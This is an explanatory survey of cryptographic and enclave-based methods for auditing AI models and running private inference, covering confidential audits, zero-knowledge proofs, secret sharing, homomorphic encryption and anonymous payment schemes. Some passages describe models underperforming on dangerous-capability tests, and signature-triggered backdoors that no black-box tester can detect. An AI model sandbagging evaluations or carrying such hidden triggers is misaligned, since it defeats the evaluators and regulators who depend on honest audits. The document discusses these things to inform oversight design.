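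The prototype was also less accurate, because the team rounded the model's weights to 4 bits to fit it into the enclave. A faster chip would solve this only for models that fit in its memory. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the rounded model got 51.4 per cent of the questions right, while the 16-bit version on the GPU got 58.9. The two gave toxic answers at similar rates, 2.4 and 2.6 per cent. On the evaluator's 400-question test, a gap of 7.5 points would be 30 questions, so a model that would have failed with a score of 60 could pass with 30. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave do the rounding and sign a statement that the small model came from the large one, but this does not show that the two behave alike.

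The team also suggests running the same audit on enclaves from several vendors, so that each party can rely on the vendor it trusts. But every vendor's enclave would then hold the weights and the questions, and a thief would need to break only one. Given the attacks researchers have published since 2025, a lab might reasonably refuse.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, use enclaves to check claims about data and training as well as test scores. They wrote four programs:

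- The dataset program reports a property of the training data, such as the ratio of men to women.
- The training program trains a model and signs the hashes of the data, the training settings and the finished weights.
- The metric program measures accuracy, fairness, or how well the model copes with inputs that someone has altered to fool it.
- The inference program signs each answer together with the hashes of the model and the question.

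Each signed statement contains hashes, so a regulator can link the statements and confirm, for example, that a particular answer came from a model trained on data with a particular demographic mix. One fairness measure is the difference between two groups' refusal rates. If a lending model refuses 30 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men, the program reports 0.10, and the regulator decides whether that is acceptable.

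Laminator accepts signed certificates from organisations the verifier trusts for facts that no program can determine, such as whether a hospital obtained its records lawfully. The verifier also keeps a list of the claims it accepts from each enclave program, so a program approved for measuring accuracy cannot be used to certify claims about training data.

Laminator's tests used Intel enclaves and models with 12,000 to 14.7 million weights. The extra work is hashing the inputs and outputs and signing the result. Duddu and colleagues expected this work to be small compared with training or testing a model, but not compared with producing a single answer.

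### OpenMined's pilots

These prototypes used public models or small ones that the researchers trained themselves. OpenMined has tried the idea with companies, starting in 2023 with a simpler arrangement that had no enclave. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial with Dailymotion, a French video platform, as part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand. Dailymotion put data about its video recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data for developing their code. It then reviewed the code and let it run on the real data. Without seeing the underlying records, the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. They had to assume that the records were complete,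 because OpenMined had not yet added a check against companies deleting them.

In 2024, OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). An enclave held the model and the institute's biology questions, and it ran only code that both sides had approved. Anthropic could read the code that put the questions to the model, but not the questions. The run took less than two hours. However, both sides used public material. The model was GPT-2, from 2019, and according to Trask and colleagues the institute used just five rows of a public dataset. The trial therefore tested whether the two organisations could jointly approve a computation. OpenMined acknowledges that the trial did not reach its main goal of protecting two organisations' confidential material.

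The pilot that Isaac and colleagues announced on 27 August 2026 used real secrets. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model on its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

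Trask and colleagues describe the method in detail but do not give the model's scores. The pilot is therefore evidence that a developer and a government institute can run such a test, but not evidence of how safe the model is. The paper's figure of under 5 per cent extra computing comes from NVIDIA's own tests, not the pilot.

The hardest design question was how to let each side hide some of its code while assuring the other that the hidden part was harmless. Even a secret program is built from elementary operations, such as adding two matrices, that reveal nothing on their own. OpenMined's solution therefore lets a developer black out part of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden part uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google could not meet this condition for all of Gemini's code. The enclave's operating system left a smaller gap in verification.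 Its source code is public, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical file from it because the build uses private signing keys.

Whoever launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle has shifted from computing to the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. That time would grow with every new test, since both sides have to approve each piece of code.

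### Audits by zero-knowledge proof

A proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but the developer would have to see the questions. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* and use public tests. A zk-SNARK is a succinct zero-knowledge proof. The developer converts its model into a form the proof system can handle, runs it on the test and generates a proof for each answer. Every proof contains the same hash of the weights, so a reader can confirm that one model gave all the answers. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that it came from a model with that hash.

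The team demonstrated the method on several kinds of model, including image classifiers and a language model with 250,000 weights. Proving one token from the language model took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte file of setup data. At that speed, proving a one-token answer to each of the evaluator's 400 questions would take almost 13 days. At the speed Anthropic reported for FlashProve in 2026, one GPU could prove 400 passes of 1,024 tokens in about an hour for a model with 1.6 million times as many weights, though that doesn't include proving that the answers were marked correctly.

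*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that also lets the auditor ask about the training data. The developer first commits to the training data and the final weights, then proves that it obtained the weights by training on that data. A public source of randomness determines the order of the examples, so the developer cannot choose a favorable one. An auditor then proposes a function F, and the developer computes F(data, weights) and proves that the output is correct. The auditor learns the output but not the data or the weights.

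One of their examples is an audit for censorship. Suppose a film-maker suspects that a recommendation service is hiding her film. The auditor can estimate where the service's model ranks the film by comparing its score with those of randomly chosen films. The number of comparisons needed is

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With δ at 10 per cent, an error of 5 percentage points requires 600 comparisons and an error of 1 point requires 14,979. These are the sample sizes that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used, and the proofs cost 42 cents and $10.59.

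They also priced a copyright audit, which cost $108, or about 10 cents a photograph. For each of 1,020 flower photographs in a training set, the developer proves that the picture's main features differ from those of the copyright holder's picture. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, tested how a recommendation model would have behaved with different training, which required proving the training twice. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare that with the $13 million average cost of a financial audit for a company in the S&P 500. This comparison favors the cryptographic audits, since companies of that size use far larger models than the ones tested.

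An audit of this kind would give the novelist who suspects a lab of training on her books better evidence than a test score, because F could search the committed training data for passages that resemble hers. But the first stage requires a proof of the whole training run, which isn't feasible for a large language model. ZkAudit also reveals the model's design. It doesn't protect against poisoned data (examples that someone has manipulated to make the model misbehave), because training on such data still produces a valid proof.

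The developer can also refuse a question. F could be defined to output the entire training set, so the two sides have to negotiate what F may reveal.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks where the parties trust only cryptography and want evidence they can verify again later. It recommends sampled proofs for services with heavy traffic, and enclaves where the parties trust the hardware.

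| Audit | Date | Largest model | Reported time or cost | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 2024 | Language model, 250,000 weights | 46 minutes to prove one token | Weights |
| ZkAudit | 2024 | Small image and recommendation models | $0.42 to $8,456 per audit | Weights and training data |
| Laminator | 2024 | Image model, 14.7 million weights | Time to hash and sign | Weights and training data |
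| OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK institute | 2024 | GPT-2 | Under two hours | Nothing, since both sides used public material |
| Attestable Audits | 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights at 4 bits | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Weights and test questions |
| OpenMined with Google | 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Not published | Weights and test questions |

### Poor tests and unexpected answers

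All of these methods can show that a score is correct, but South and colleagues admit that such evidence is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) quotes a finding from earlier joint exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". If the settings S allow the model one attempt at each question and no web search, while customers get several attempts and a search engine, a verified score could badly understate what the model can help customers do.

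A model can also score low on a test of dangerous capabilities by performing below its ability. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that do this during evaluations. A lab could train its model to give wrong answers to anything that looks like an exam question about pathogens, and the enclave would accurately record that the model passed.

A human examiner may notice that the model refuses a question in English but starts to answer it in another language, and she can then repeat the other questions in that language. A marking program that the evaluator and the lab agreed on beforehand will just record a refusal. The evaluator can propose a second test, but the lab has to approve its code, and each extra result gives the lab more information about her questions.

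The deepest audits examine a model's internal computations. In activation probing, researchers read the numbers that a model computes while it processes text, to find out, for instance, whether it represents a question as a test. In representation steering, they change those numbers and see how the answers change. Trask and colleagues list both among the evaluations for which evaluators request, and sometimes get, the model's weights. An enclave could run such code while keeping the weights secret, but the results are computed from them, so a dishonest evaluator could choose probes that reconstruct the weights piece by piece. The lab would therefore have to review every probe, and an investigation may need hundreds, each depending on the result of the last.

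### Backdoors that no test detects

There is a mathematical limit to what an auditor can learn by questioning a model, even with unlimited questions. A backdoor is a hidden rule that lets someone who knows a secret change a model's output. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, and Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved two main results about backdoors, which hold under different conditions.

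The most important result for a blind audit is that a dishonest trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". The backdoor uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check. The trainer adds a component that treats some of the input's least important digits as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the component reverses the model's decision. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as before. A corrupt bank employee with the key could get any loan approved by adjusting the last digits of the applicant's details.

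To expose the backdoor by questioning the model, a tester would have to submit an input with a valid signature, which means forging one. The theorem therefore states that no efficient tester can find even a single input on which the altered model and the original differ. It has three conditions:

- Secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe.
- The tester sees only the model's answers and not its weights.
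- The tester's computing time is limited. In the theorem, it can grow only polynomially with the length of the key.

The evaluator in the lab's case is in this position. If she could read the weights, she might find the component that checks signatures. The theorem is about classifiers, but the same trick should work in a language model, which could refuse every question about pathogens unless the prompt contained a valid signature.

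The other result covers testers who have the weights and the training data, but only for much simpler models, with a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and never updates. A dishonest trainer draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but has a secret direction built in, then trains the rest of the model honestly. A small change to the input along that direction flips the answer. Detecting the difference would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which researchers believe to be as hard as the problems behind modern encryption. A similar result for networks with one layer of ReLU functions rests on a different assumption. Neither proof extends to deep networks such as language models.

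Proofs of training could rule out some backdoors that testing cannot detect. Honest training would not produce a component that checks signatures, so a lab that had added one could not prove that its weights came from the declared procedure. If the lab also had to draw its starting weights from a public source of randomness, it could not build in a secret direction. For frontier models, though, such proofs are still only a research plan.

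### Lucky passes and revealing results

A lab that tries many versions can also pass by luck. Suppose a model has an 11 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, so it would average 44 right answers and ought to fail. It would still score below 40, and pass, about 24 per cent of the time. If the lab submitted five such versions and their scores varied independently, at least one would pass about 75 per cent of the time. A log of every attempt would show any failures as well as the passes. It would not show the lab's private practice runs on similar questions, or the other evaluators it considered before choosing a lenient one.

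South and colleagues describe two ways to release an evaluation. The developer can publish every answer with its proof, which lets others look for problems that the overall score hides. For example, a face recognition system with good overall accuracy may do much better on white men than on other people. But competitors could use the published answers to train a copy of the model. The developer can instead add a further proof that reveals only the score, in which case nobody outside can discover differences between groups. In a test about weapons, the evaluator also has a reason to choose the second option, because the answers themselves could be dangerous.

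### Embedded evaluators, outside auditors and audit laws

The alternative is for the company to host evaluators from outside organisations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies do this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), and committed Anthropic to it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Illinois will legally require audits of AI developers from 2028.

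Unlike a fixed marking program, an embedded evaluator can follow up on an odd answer, question the engineers, and judge whether a test measures anything useful. She may also hear about a model that the lab never registered. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report notes that outside evaluators often have few resources and a limited view of how developers build their models. Embedding evaluators in the company would address the second problem.

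But customers would have to take the auditor's word for what she found. The lab controls her access and could withdraw it, and a confidentiality agreement might stop her from explaining why she left. If she runs her questions on the lab's ordinary servers, the lab can read them. She also cannot watch the model answer millions of customers, so she cannot know whether each of them gets the version she examined.

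An auditor appointed under the accord could examine matters that no computation captures, such as who can approve a release and whether staff can raise concerns. But a company that disliked the findings could end the arrangement without breaking any law. A legal requirement is stronger because it can force a reluctant lab to take part, which cryptography cannot do. Beers and Toner point out that in OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025, the model's owner could reject any question. They suggest legislation that would require companies to accept important research, and they want the law to protect auditors from lawsuits and account suspensions.

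| Question | Confidential audit with an enclave or proofs | Evaluator or auditor with inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Did the registered model get this score? | Anyone can check | Outsiders must trust her report |
| Did this customer get the registered model? | Yes, for each answer with evidence attached | Only if she was watching |
| Could the lab read the secret questions? | No, if the test ran in an enclave and nobody broke into it | Depends on where she runs the test |
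| Does the test measure the danger? | Cannot say | She can judge, and change the test |
| Does the lab have another, unregistered model? | Cannot say | She may find out |
| Does the lab have to take part? | No | Only if a law requires it |

The two approaches could cover some of each other's gaps. An embedded evaluator could confirm that M is the fingerprint of the model the lab intends to sell and that its engineers have not prepared a special version for the test. The outside evaluator could then run her questions in an enclave, and customers could check their answers against the log. If the lab later dismissed the embedded evaluator, existing log entries would remain valid, but there would be no embedded evaluator to make the same checks on the next model.

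## Sharing data and using models without revealing either

An evaluator can hide her questions from the lab by testing the model inside an enclave. Customers normally send their questions in readable form, because ordinary inference requires it. But a hospital might want a model's opinion on a patient's notes without showing them to the company that runs the model. Multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption both make this possible without the trust in a chip maker that an enclave requires, though they are much slower than ordinary inference. Both can also let organisations that distrust one another compute a joint result without sharing their data.

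### Adding and multiplying secret shares

Multiparty computation on AI models usually relies on secret sharing, which the hospitals in the earlier example used to split their case counts between two companies. The pieces are called shares. Suppose a client wants two servers, A and B, to calculate with the numbers 7 and 5. All the arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 107 counts as 7. To split 7, the client picks 62 at random for server A and sends 45 to server B, because 62 + 45 = 107. It splits 5 into 81 and 24 in the same way.

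To add the two secrets, each server adds its own shares. Server A gets 62 + 81 = 143, which becomes 43, and server B gets 45 + 24 = 69. The client adds the results and gets 112, which becomes 12. The servers don't need to exchange any messages to do this, or to multiply a secret by a public number. So if the model's weights are public, each server can multiply its shares by them on its own.

Multiplying two secrets takes an extra step. If each server multiplied its own two shares, the results would be 22 and 80, which add up to 2 instead of 35. The missing products, 62 × 24 and 45 × 81, each combine a share from one server with a share from the other. The servers account for these products with a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. The triple consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, which a helper called the dealer prepares in advance and splits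 into shares.

| Number | True value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| y | 5 | 81 | 24 |
| a | 31 | 64 | 67 |
| b | 52 | 19 | 33 |
| c = a × b | 12 | 85 | 27 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. The servers exchange the results and learn that x − a is 76 and y − b is 53, after wrapping. This does not reveal x or y, because a and b are random.
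2. Call these differences d and e. Since x = a + d and y = b + e, the product xy equals c + d × b + e × a + d × e. Each server computes its share of the first three terms, and server A also adds d × e.
3. Server A ends up with 49 and server B with 86. They add up to 135, which becomes 35.

The servers can use each triple only once, because using the same value *a* for two secrets would reveal the difference between them. They can batch many multiplications into one exchange of messages, but each layer of a model needs the previous layer's results, so models with more layers need more exchanges, and a slow network delays every answer.

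The two servers must not collude, because together they could add 62 and 45 to recover the secret. The dealer must not collude with either server, since a server that has seen d = 76 needs only a = 31 to work out that x is 7.

### Comparing secret numbers

Models also use functions that depend on comparisons, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. *CryptPEFT* describes one method for computing them, which begins by converting the shares into shares of binary digits. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses a faster method called function secret sharing, in which the dealer splits a function into two keys.

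The numbers from 50 to 99 can stand for negative ones, so that 99 means −1. To let the servers check whether a secret x is below 50, the dealer picks a random mask, say 40, and gives each server a share of it. The servers use their shares to reveal x + 40, which is 47 if x is 7. If x is between 0 and 49, the masked number is between 40 and 89. The dealer splits the test for that range into two keys, neither of which reveals the limits on its own. Each server applies its key to 47 and gets a random-looking bit. The two bits differ if x is below 50 and match otherwise.

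Every masked number needs fresh keys in every run, so the servers use up a lot of prepared material. Ma and colleagues found that comparisons and rescaling account for most of the overhead of such systems on GPUs. They wrote a compiler that turns all these functions into the same two kinds of step. The resulting system ran 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as *SIGMA*, the leading system from 2024, and its keys were 20 to 24 per cent smaller. Their security proof assumes that at most one server is corrupt and that the corrupt server still follows the protocol.

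### Homomorphic encryption and noise

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, which never has the key. A toy version, simplified from a scheme that Gentry uses to explain the idea, shows why it is slow. Let the secret key be 1,000,003. To encrypt 7, the client adds a random multiple of the key and some noise, which is a small multiple of 100:

- 7 becomes 4 × 1,000,003 + 200 + 7 = 4,000,219.
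- 5 becomes 9 × 1,000,003 + 300 + 5 = 9,000,332.

To decrypt a number, the client divides it by the key and keeps the last two digits of the remainder. The server can add the two encrypted numbers to get 13,000,551. When the client divides this by the key, the remainder is 512, so the answer is 12. If the server multiplies the encrypted numbers instead, the remainder is 207 × 305 = 63,135, which gives the correct answer, 35.

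One multiplication has increased the noise from 200 and 300 to 63,100. Multiplying by the encrypted 7 again would give 63,135 × 207, or about 13 million. That is larger than the key, so the remainder would be 68,906 and the client would read 6 instead of 45. Noise grows slowly with addition and quickly with multiplication, so the server can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row.

In Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, the server runs the decryption procedure on the encrypted number, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a fresh encryption of the same value with less noise, and the server never sees the value itself. Current systems for language models use the CKKS scheme, which handles approximate numbers and packs thousands of them into one encrypted block. *Cachemir* (2026) allows 13 successive multiplications before bootstrapping, and bootstrapping itself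 takes 15. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 18.8 milliseconds for one bootstrapping operation on an H100, and running a language model requires a great many.

Functions such as exponentials and division are also harder to compute, because CKKS can directly compute only additions and multiplications. The server has to replace each function with a polynomial that is accurate over some range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 gives 2.67 for the exponential of 1, close to the true value of 2.72. For the exponential of 5 it gives 39, while the true value is 148. A wider range requires a polynomial with higher powers, which takes more multiplications and therefore more bootstrapping.

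A few extreme values inside the model can therefore make every calculation require more computation. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces them by putting a fixed public text before the question and mixing the model's internal values so that no single one gets very large. It also adds safety margins, because the server cannot see whether a value falls outside the range.

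A single client holds the only key, so it doesn't have to trust others not to collude. If several hospitals encrypted their records under one key, whoever held it could read all the records. To prevent this, the hospitals would have to split the key among themselves and trust that not enough of them would collude to reassemble it.

### What private inference costs

SIGMA ran Llama 2 with 13 billion weights in 44 seconds and GPT-2 in 1.6 seconds, 11 to 19 times as fast as earlier systems that also used GPUs and material prepared in advance.

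*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, August 2026) reports a two-server protocol about 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA. At that ratio, SIGMA's 44 seconds would fall to between three and four seconds. The servers do no more computing than they would for ordinary inference. A client can use the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 while storing 179 megabytes, instead of the 140 gigabytes it would need to run the model itself. The protocol tolerates servers that break its rules, provided they do not collude, and the client can check the result using information that the model's owner publishes. These figures come from a preprint by the protocol's designers.

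The protocol works only for models with public weights, so it would not suit a lab that wants to sell access to a secret model. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) note in *Maverick* that whoever sets up the checking information must also not collude with the server doing the work.

Merbaum and colleagues' own system, Maverick, needs only one server. The client hides a number by adding a mask, sends it to the server to be multiplied by a public weight, and subtracts the mask's contribution afterwards. If the number is 7, the mask 20 and the weight 3, the server receives 27 and returns 81, and the client subtracts 60 to get 21. Computing the 60 directly would take as much effort as the multiplication the client wanted to avoid. Maverick therefore builds each mask by mixing a few columns of a public table whose products with the weights are already known, so the client only has to mix the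 matching products. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the server should be unable to tell these masks from random numbers.

The client computes the remaining functions itself, so each matrix multiplication requires a round trip over the network. If generating a token took 200 round trips of 10 milliseconds, the client would spend two seconds per token waiting. Maverick's private mode is therefore meant for machines in the same data centre, such as a GPU in an enclave that passes most of its work to GPUs outside the enclave. In a test on Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights, the trusted GPU spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each token, not counting the time to prepare the masks.

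Homomorphic encryption has also become much faster. In 2025 a system called THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, on one GPU. By November 2026, You and colleagues had run the same task in 24.6 seconds, and Llama 3 with 8 billion weights in 94.5 seconds.

| System | Date | Model | Reported time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (secret sharing) | 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 44 seconds | Two servers with GPUs |
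| THOR (homomorphic) | 2025 | BERT-Base | 602 seconds | One A100 |
| Sylph (homomorphic) | January 2026 | Llama 3, 8 billion weights, 128 private tokens | 116 seconds; 20 seconds on eight GPUs | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Themis (homomorphic, open source) | September 2026 | Llama 3, 8 billion weights, 128 tokens | 366 seconds | One H100 |
| TurboFHE (homomorphic) | November 2026 | Llama 3, 8 billion weights, 128 private tokens | 94.5 seconds | One H100 |
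| TurboFHE (homomorphic) | November 2026 | Same as above | 21.6 seconds | Eight RTX PRO 6000s |

Fan and colleagues' system is called Themis. The Llama 3 figures cover only processing the question, which is 128 tokens long, or fewer than 100 English words. Writing a reply takes another pass for each token. Adding GPUs gives a limited speedup because some steps have to wait for others. TurboFHE ran less than four times as fast on eight GPUs as on one. Memory is another obstacle. *Cerium* (2025) describes the encrypted version of this Llama 3 model as a terabyte-scale workload, while the unencrypted weights take up about 16 gigabytes.

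By a rough calculation, TurboFHE's 94.5 seconds is about 9,000 to 23,000 times as long as ordinary inference would take on an H100. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, so 128 tokens in a model with 8 billion weights take about 2 trillion operations. An H100 can do almost 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and would finish in 4 to 10 milliseconds if it ran at a fifth to a half of that speed. The verification scheme described earlier, which hides a test inside a private question, used SIGMA and took 22 seconds for 128 tokens on a model with 7 billion weights. By the same arithmetic, that is 2,400 to 6,000 times as long as an H100 would need.

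For comparison, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that enclaves on ordinary processors reduced throughput by under 10 per cent and increased latency by up to 20 per cent. A hospital that trusts the chip maker therefore has little reason to use either kind of cryptography today.

### What the provider can still see

Private inference hides the content of a question but can still reveal other information about it. In Themis, the number of tokens and the time taken are public. Ma and colleagues also let the servers see the sizes of the calculations, but ensure that these sizes do not depend on the secret masks. If a hospital sends 4,000 tokens at a time, the provider might infer that it is submitting whole case files. The client can pad every question to the same length, but a 100-token question padded to 4,000 would take as much computation as a real 4,000-token question. The provider also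 knows who is asking and when, unless something else hides the client's identity. Fan and colleagues assume that the server runs the agreed calculation, and do not try to hide the model's weights.

Hiding the question from the provider also hides misuse. Providers use software to flag requests for help with weapons or fraud, but here it would receive only encrypted data or random shares. A provider could run the software on the encrypted question, but the result would also be encrypted, and only the client could read it. With secret sharing, the two servers could agree to reveal only whether the software had flagged the question. The software would need to be reliable, because neither server could read the question to check for a mistake.

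### Querying a platform's data

Some uses in AI governance avoid these costs because they need only simple calculations on the data. OpenMined's trial with Dailymotion for the Christchurch Call, described earlier, needed no encrypted computation because the company already held the data in readable form and could run the researchers' code itself.

Secret sharing would help if the researchers wanted to combine records from several platforms. Each platform could split its count of people who had seen a terrorist video between two independent organisations, as the hospitals did with cases of a rare illness. The total would double-count anyone who watched on two platforms. Avoiding that would require matching individual users across platforms, which is harder to do privately and needs a shared identifier.

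### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order want to check that a customer is not assembling a dangerous virus. The customer's sequence may be a trade secret, and a complete list of dangerous sequences could help someone who wanted to make one. SecureDNA, a free screening system, checks the sequence against such a list without revealing either to the other side. Its designers include Yao, who posed the millionaires' problem, and Rivest, who helped propose homomorphic encryption.

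SecureDNA cuts a DNA order into overlapping fragments and compares a fingerprint of each one with the fingerprints of known hazards. The fingerprints depend on a secret key, which several servers hold in shares. If they were ordinary hashes, anyone with the list of hazard fingerprints could hash the genomes of known viruses and see which ones matched.

A toy example shows how a company can get a fragment's fingerprint without showing the fragment to the key servers. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Suppose the fragment's ordinary hash is 2 and the key is 5, split between two servers as 2 and 3.

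1. The company picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8 to both servers.
2. One server returns 8², which leaves 18, and the other returns 8³, which leaves 6.
3. The company multiplies the replies to get 108, which leaves 16.
4. It removes its random number by raising 16 to the fourth power, which leaves 9. The power is 4 because exponents here repeat every 11 steps and 3 × 4 = 12, which counts as 1.

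The fragment's fingerprint is 2⁵ = 32, which also leaves a remainder of 9, so the company has the right answer even though neither server saw the 2 or knew the whole key. The company then looks up 9 in the list of hazards. If enough key servers colluded with whoever ran the list, they could compute fingerprints themselves and test guesses about what customers had ordered.

The developers reported in 2024 testing the system on 67 million base pairs (letters of DNA) made by companies in the United States, Europe and China. It can screen any order of 30 or more base pairs. The trial was far larger than any of the private tests of language models, because comparing fingerprints takes very little computing. However, the system screens only orders from companies that choose to use it, and recognises only the hazards and variants on its list. A customer could also try to assemble a sequence from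 pieces too short to check.

### Comparing records of misuse

Two AI companies might want to know whether people they have banned for fraud are moving from one service to the other. Neither could publish its list without exposing customers, some of whom it may have banned by mistake. They could instead use a method called private set intersection. Each company hashes its entries, such as phone numbers, raises the hashes to a secret power, and sends the results to the other company, which raises them to its own secret power. The same phone number produces the same final value whichever company's power is applied first, so the companies can find the entries they share without seeing the rest.

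AI companies could use this method to compare lists of banned customers. In 2019 Google described a browser extension that used a similar technique to warn people whose passwords appeared in stolen lists, without revealing the passwords to Google. Almost 670,000 people used it, and 1.5 per cent of the logins it checked involved a stolen password. Comparing customer lists should take no more computing than that.

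The main limits come from the records. Exact matching finds only people who use the same phone number or payment card on both services. A company could also cheat by entering its entire customer list as "banned" to learn which of them its rival had banned. The protocol could not stop this, as Yao pointed out about private inputs in general, so the companies would need to sign or commit to their lists beforehand and let somebody audit them. They would also have to agree on what counts as misuse, since a match means little if one company bans people for weapons research and the other for sharing accounts.

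### Anonymous prepaid access

These methods hide data, but a provider that knows who is paying can still build a profile of the customer. In February 2026, Davide Crapis and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed *ZK API Usage Credits*, a scheme for paying anonymously to use a language model. The provider would read each question but could not use the payment to tell who sent it, or whether two questions came from the same person.

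1. The user chooses a secret key, deposits money in a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain), and adds a hash of the key to a public Merkle tree.
2. Each request uses the next numbered ticket. The user sends a zero-knowledge proof that her hash is somewhere in the tree and that her deposit and refunds cover every ticket so far at the maximum price.
3. The provider answers, works out the actual cost and signs a refund for the rest.

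With a deposit of $100 and a maximum price of $5, the user can make 20 requests before she needs any refunds. If each request costs one cent, the refunds from those 20 requests add up to $99.80, which is enough for another 19.

Using a ticket twice reveals the user's key, and anyone who learns the key can take the user's deposit. Each ticket defines a secret line whose value at zero is the key. Each request reveals one point on the line, at a position that depends on the message. Suppose the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step. A message at position 2 reveals the value 13, but the key stays hidden because many different lines pass through that point. If the user uses the same ticket for another message, at position 5, the provider also gets the value 22. The line rises by 9 over three steps, so its slope is 3 and its value at zero is 13 − 6 = 7. Each ticket also has a fixed tag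 that shows when it has been used before.

Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit, which the provider can destroy if the user breaks its rules, for example by asking for instructions to build a weapon. The provider cannot keep the money, so it gains nothing directly from false accusations. The blockchain records each penalty, so outsiders can see how often a provider imposes them. The proposal leaves unclear how the contract would find the right deposit to destroy, since the ticket's tag is not supposed to identify its owner.

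The discussion that followed raised other problems. The user's deposit is a public transaction, and if she bought the currency from an exchange that checks identities, observers can learn who she is. She could also make nine requests, then deliberately spend a ticket twice and claim her own deposit before the provider collects its payment. One reader suggested locking the deposit for a while so the provider could dispute the claim.

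A commenter, omarespejel, formerly of Hugging Face, argued that the length and timing of answers could link requests even if the payments did not. He proposed charging fixed prices for a few standard sizes, which would also remove the need for refunds, and estimated that users would pay 20 to 40 per cent more. Another participant replied that without refunds his own costs would be about 100 times higher, because the cost of a request is so unpredictable. He accepted that users would also need to hide their network traffic and use a small local model to remove personal details. But he argued that even if the provider linked 80 per cent of someone's requests, the other 20 per cent would stay anonymous.

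Some readers doubted that anyone would pay for such a service, since people who badly want privacy can run a model themselves. But anonymous usage limits are needed for more than language models. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) discusses such limits for bots and AI agents that visit websites.

Unlinkable requests make some kinds of misuse harder to detect. The provider reads every question, so it can still refuse one that is plainly about building a weapon. But someone who splits a dangerous project into 20 harmless-looking questions would appear to be 20 different people. Banning an abuser is also harder, since he can make a new deposit with a new key. Having to pay another deposit might deter a spammer who sends thousands of requests, but probably not someone who wants help with a biological weapon.

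## Whether cryptography's advantage to defenders carries over to AI safety

Paying anonymously to use a model draws on an older idea, that people can protect themselves with cryptography instead of relying on a government or a company. In the early 1990s a group of programmers and activists called the cypherpunks built a political programme on this idea. They argued that mathematics gives the person hiding a message an advantage over anyone trying to read it, however powerful. If the same advantage carried over to AI oversight, a customer, a small regulator or a weaker state could make a powerful AI developer keep its commitments.

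### The cypherpunk argument

Hughes (1993), in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, defined privacy as the power to choose what to reveal about oneself. Someone who buys a magazine with cash does not have to say who she is. Hughes wanted electronic transactions to work the same way, with each party learning only what the transaction requires. He did not expect governments or large companies to grant this out of kindness, so he said the cypherpunks would write and publish the software themselves. He argued that a government's ban on encryption would work only where the government could enforce it.

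Some people on the cypherpunks' mailing list feared that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had computers powerful enough to break their codes. Timothy May, another founder of the group, replied in *Comments on NSA* (1993) that the encryptor always wins the race, even as the weaker side. His example was RSA, a form of encryption that stays secure as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. If the NSA's supercomputers managed to break a 512-bit key, the user could simply switch to a 1,024-bit one.

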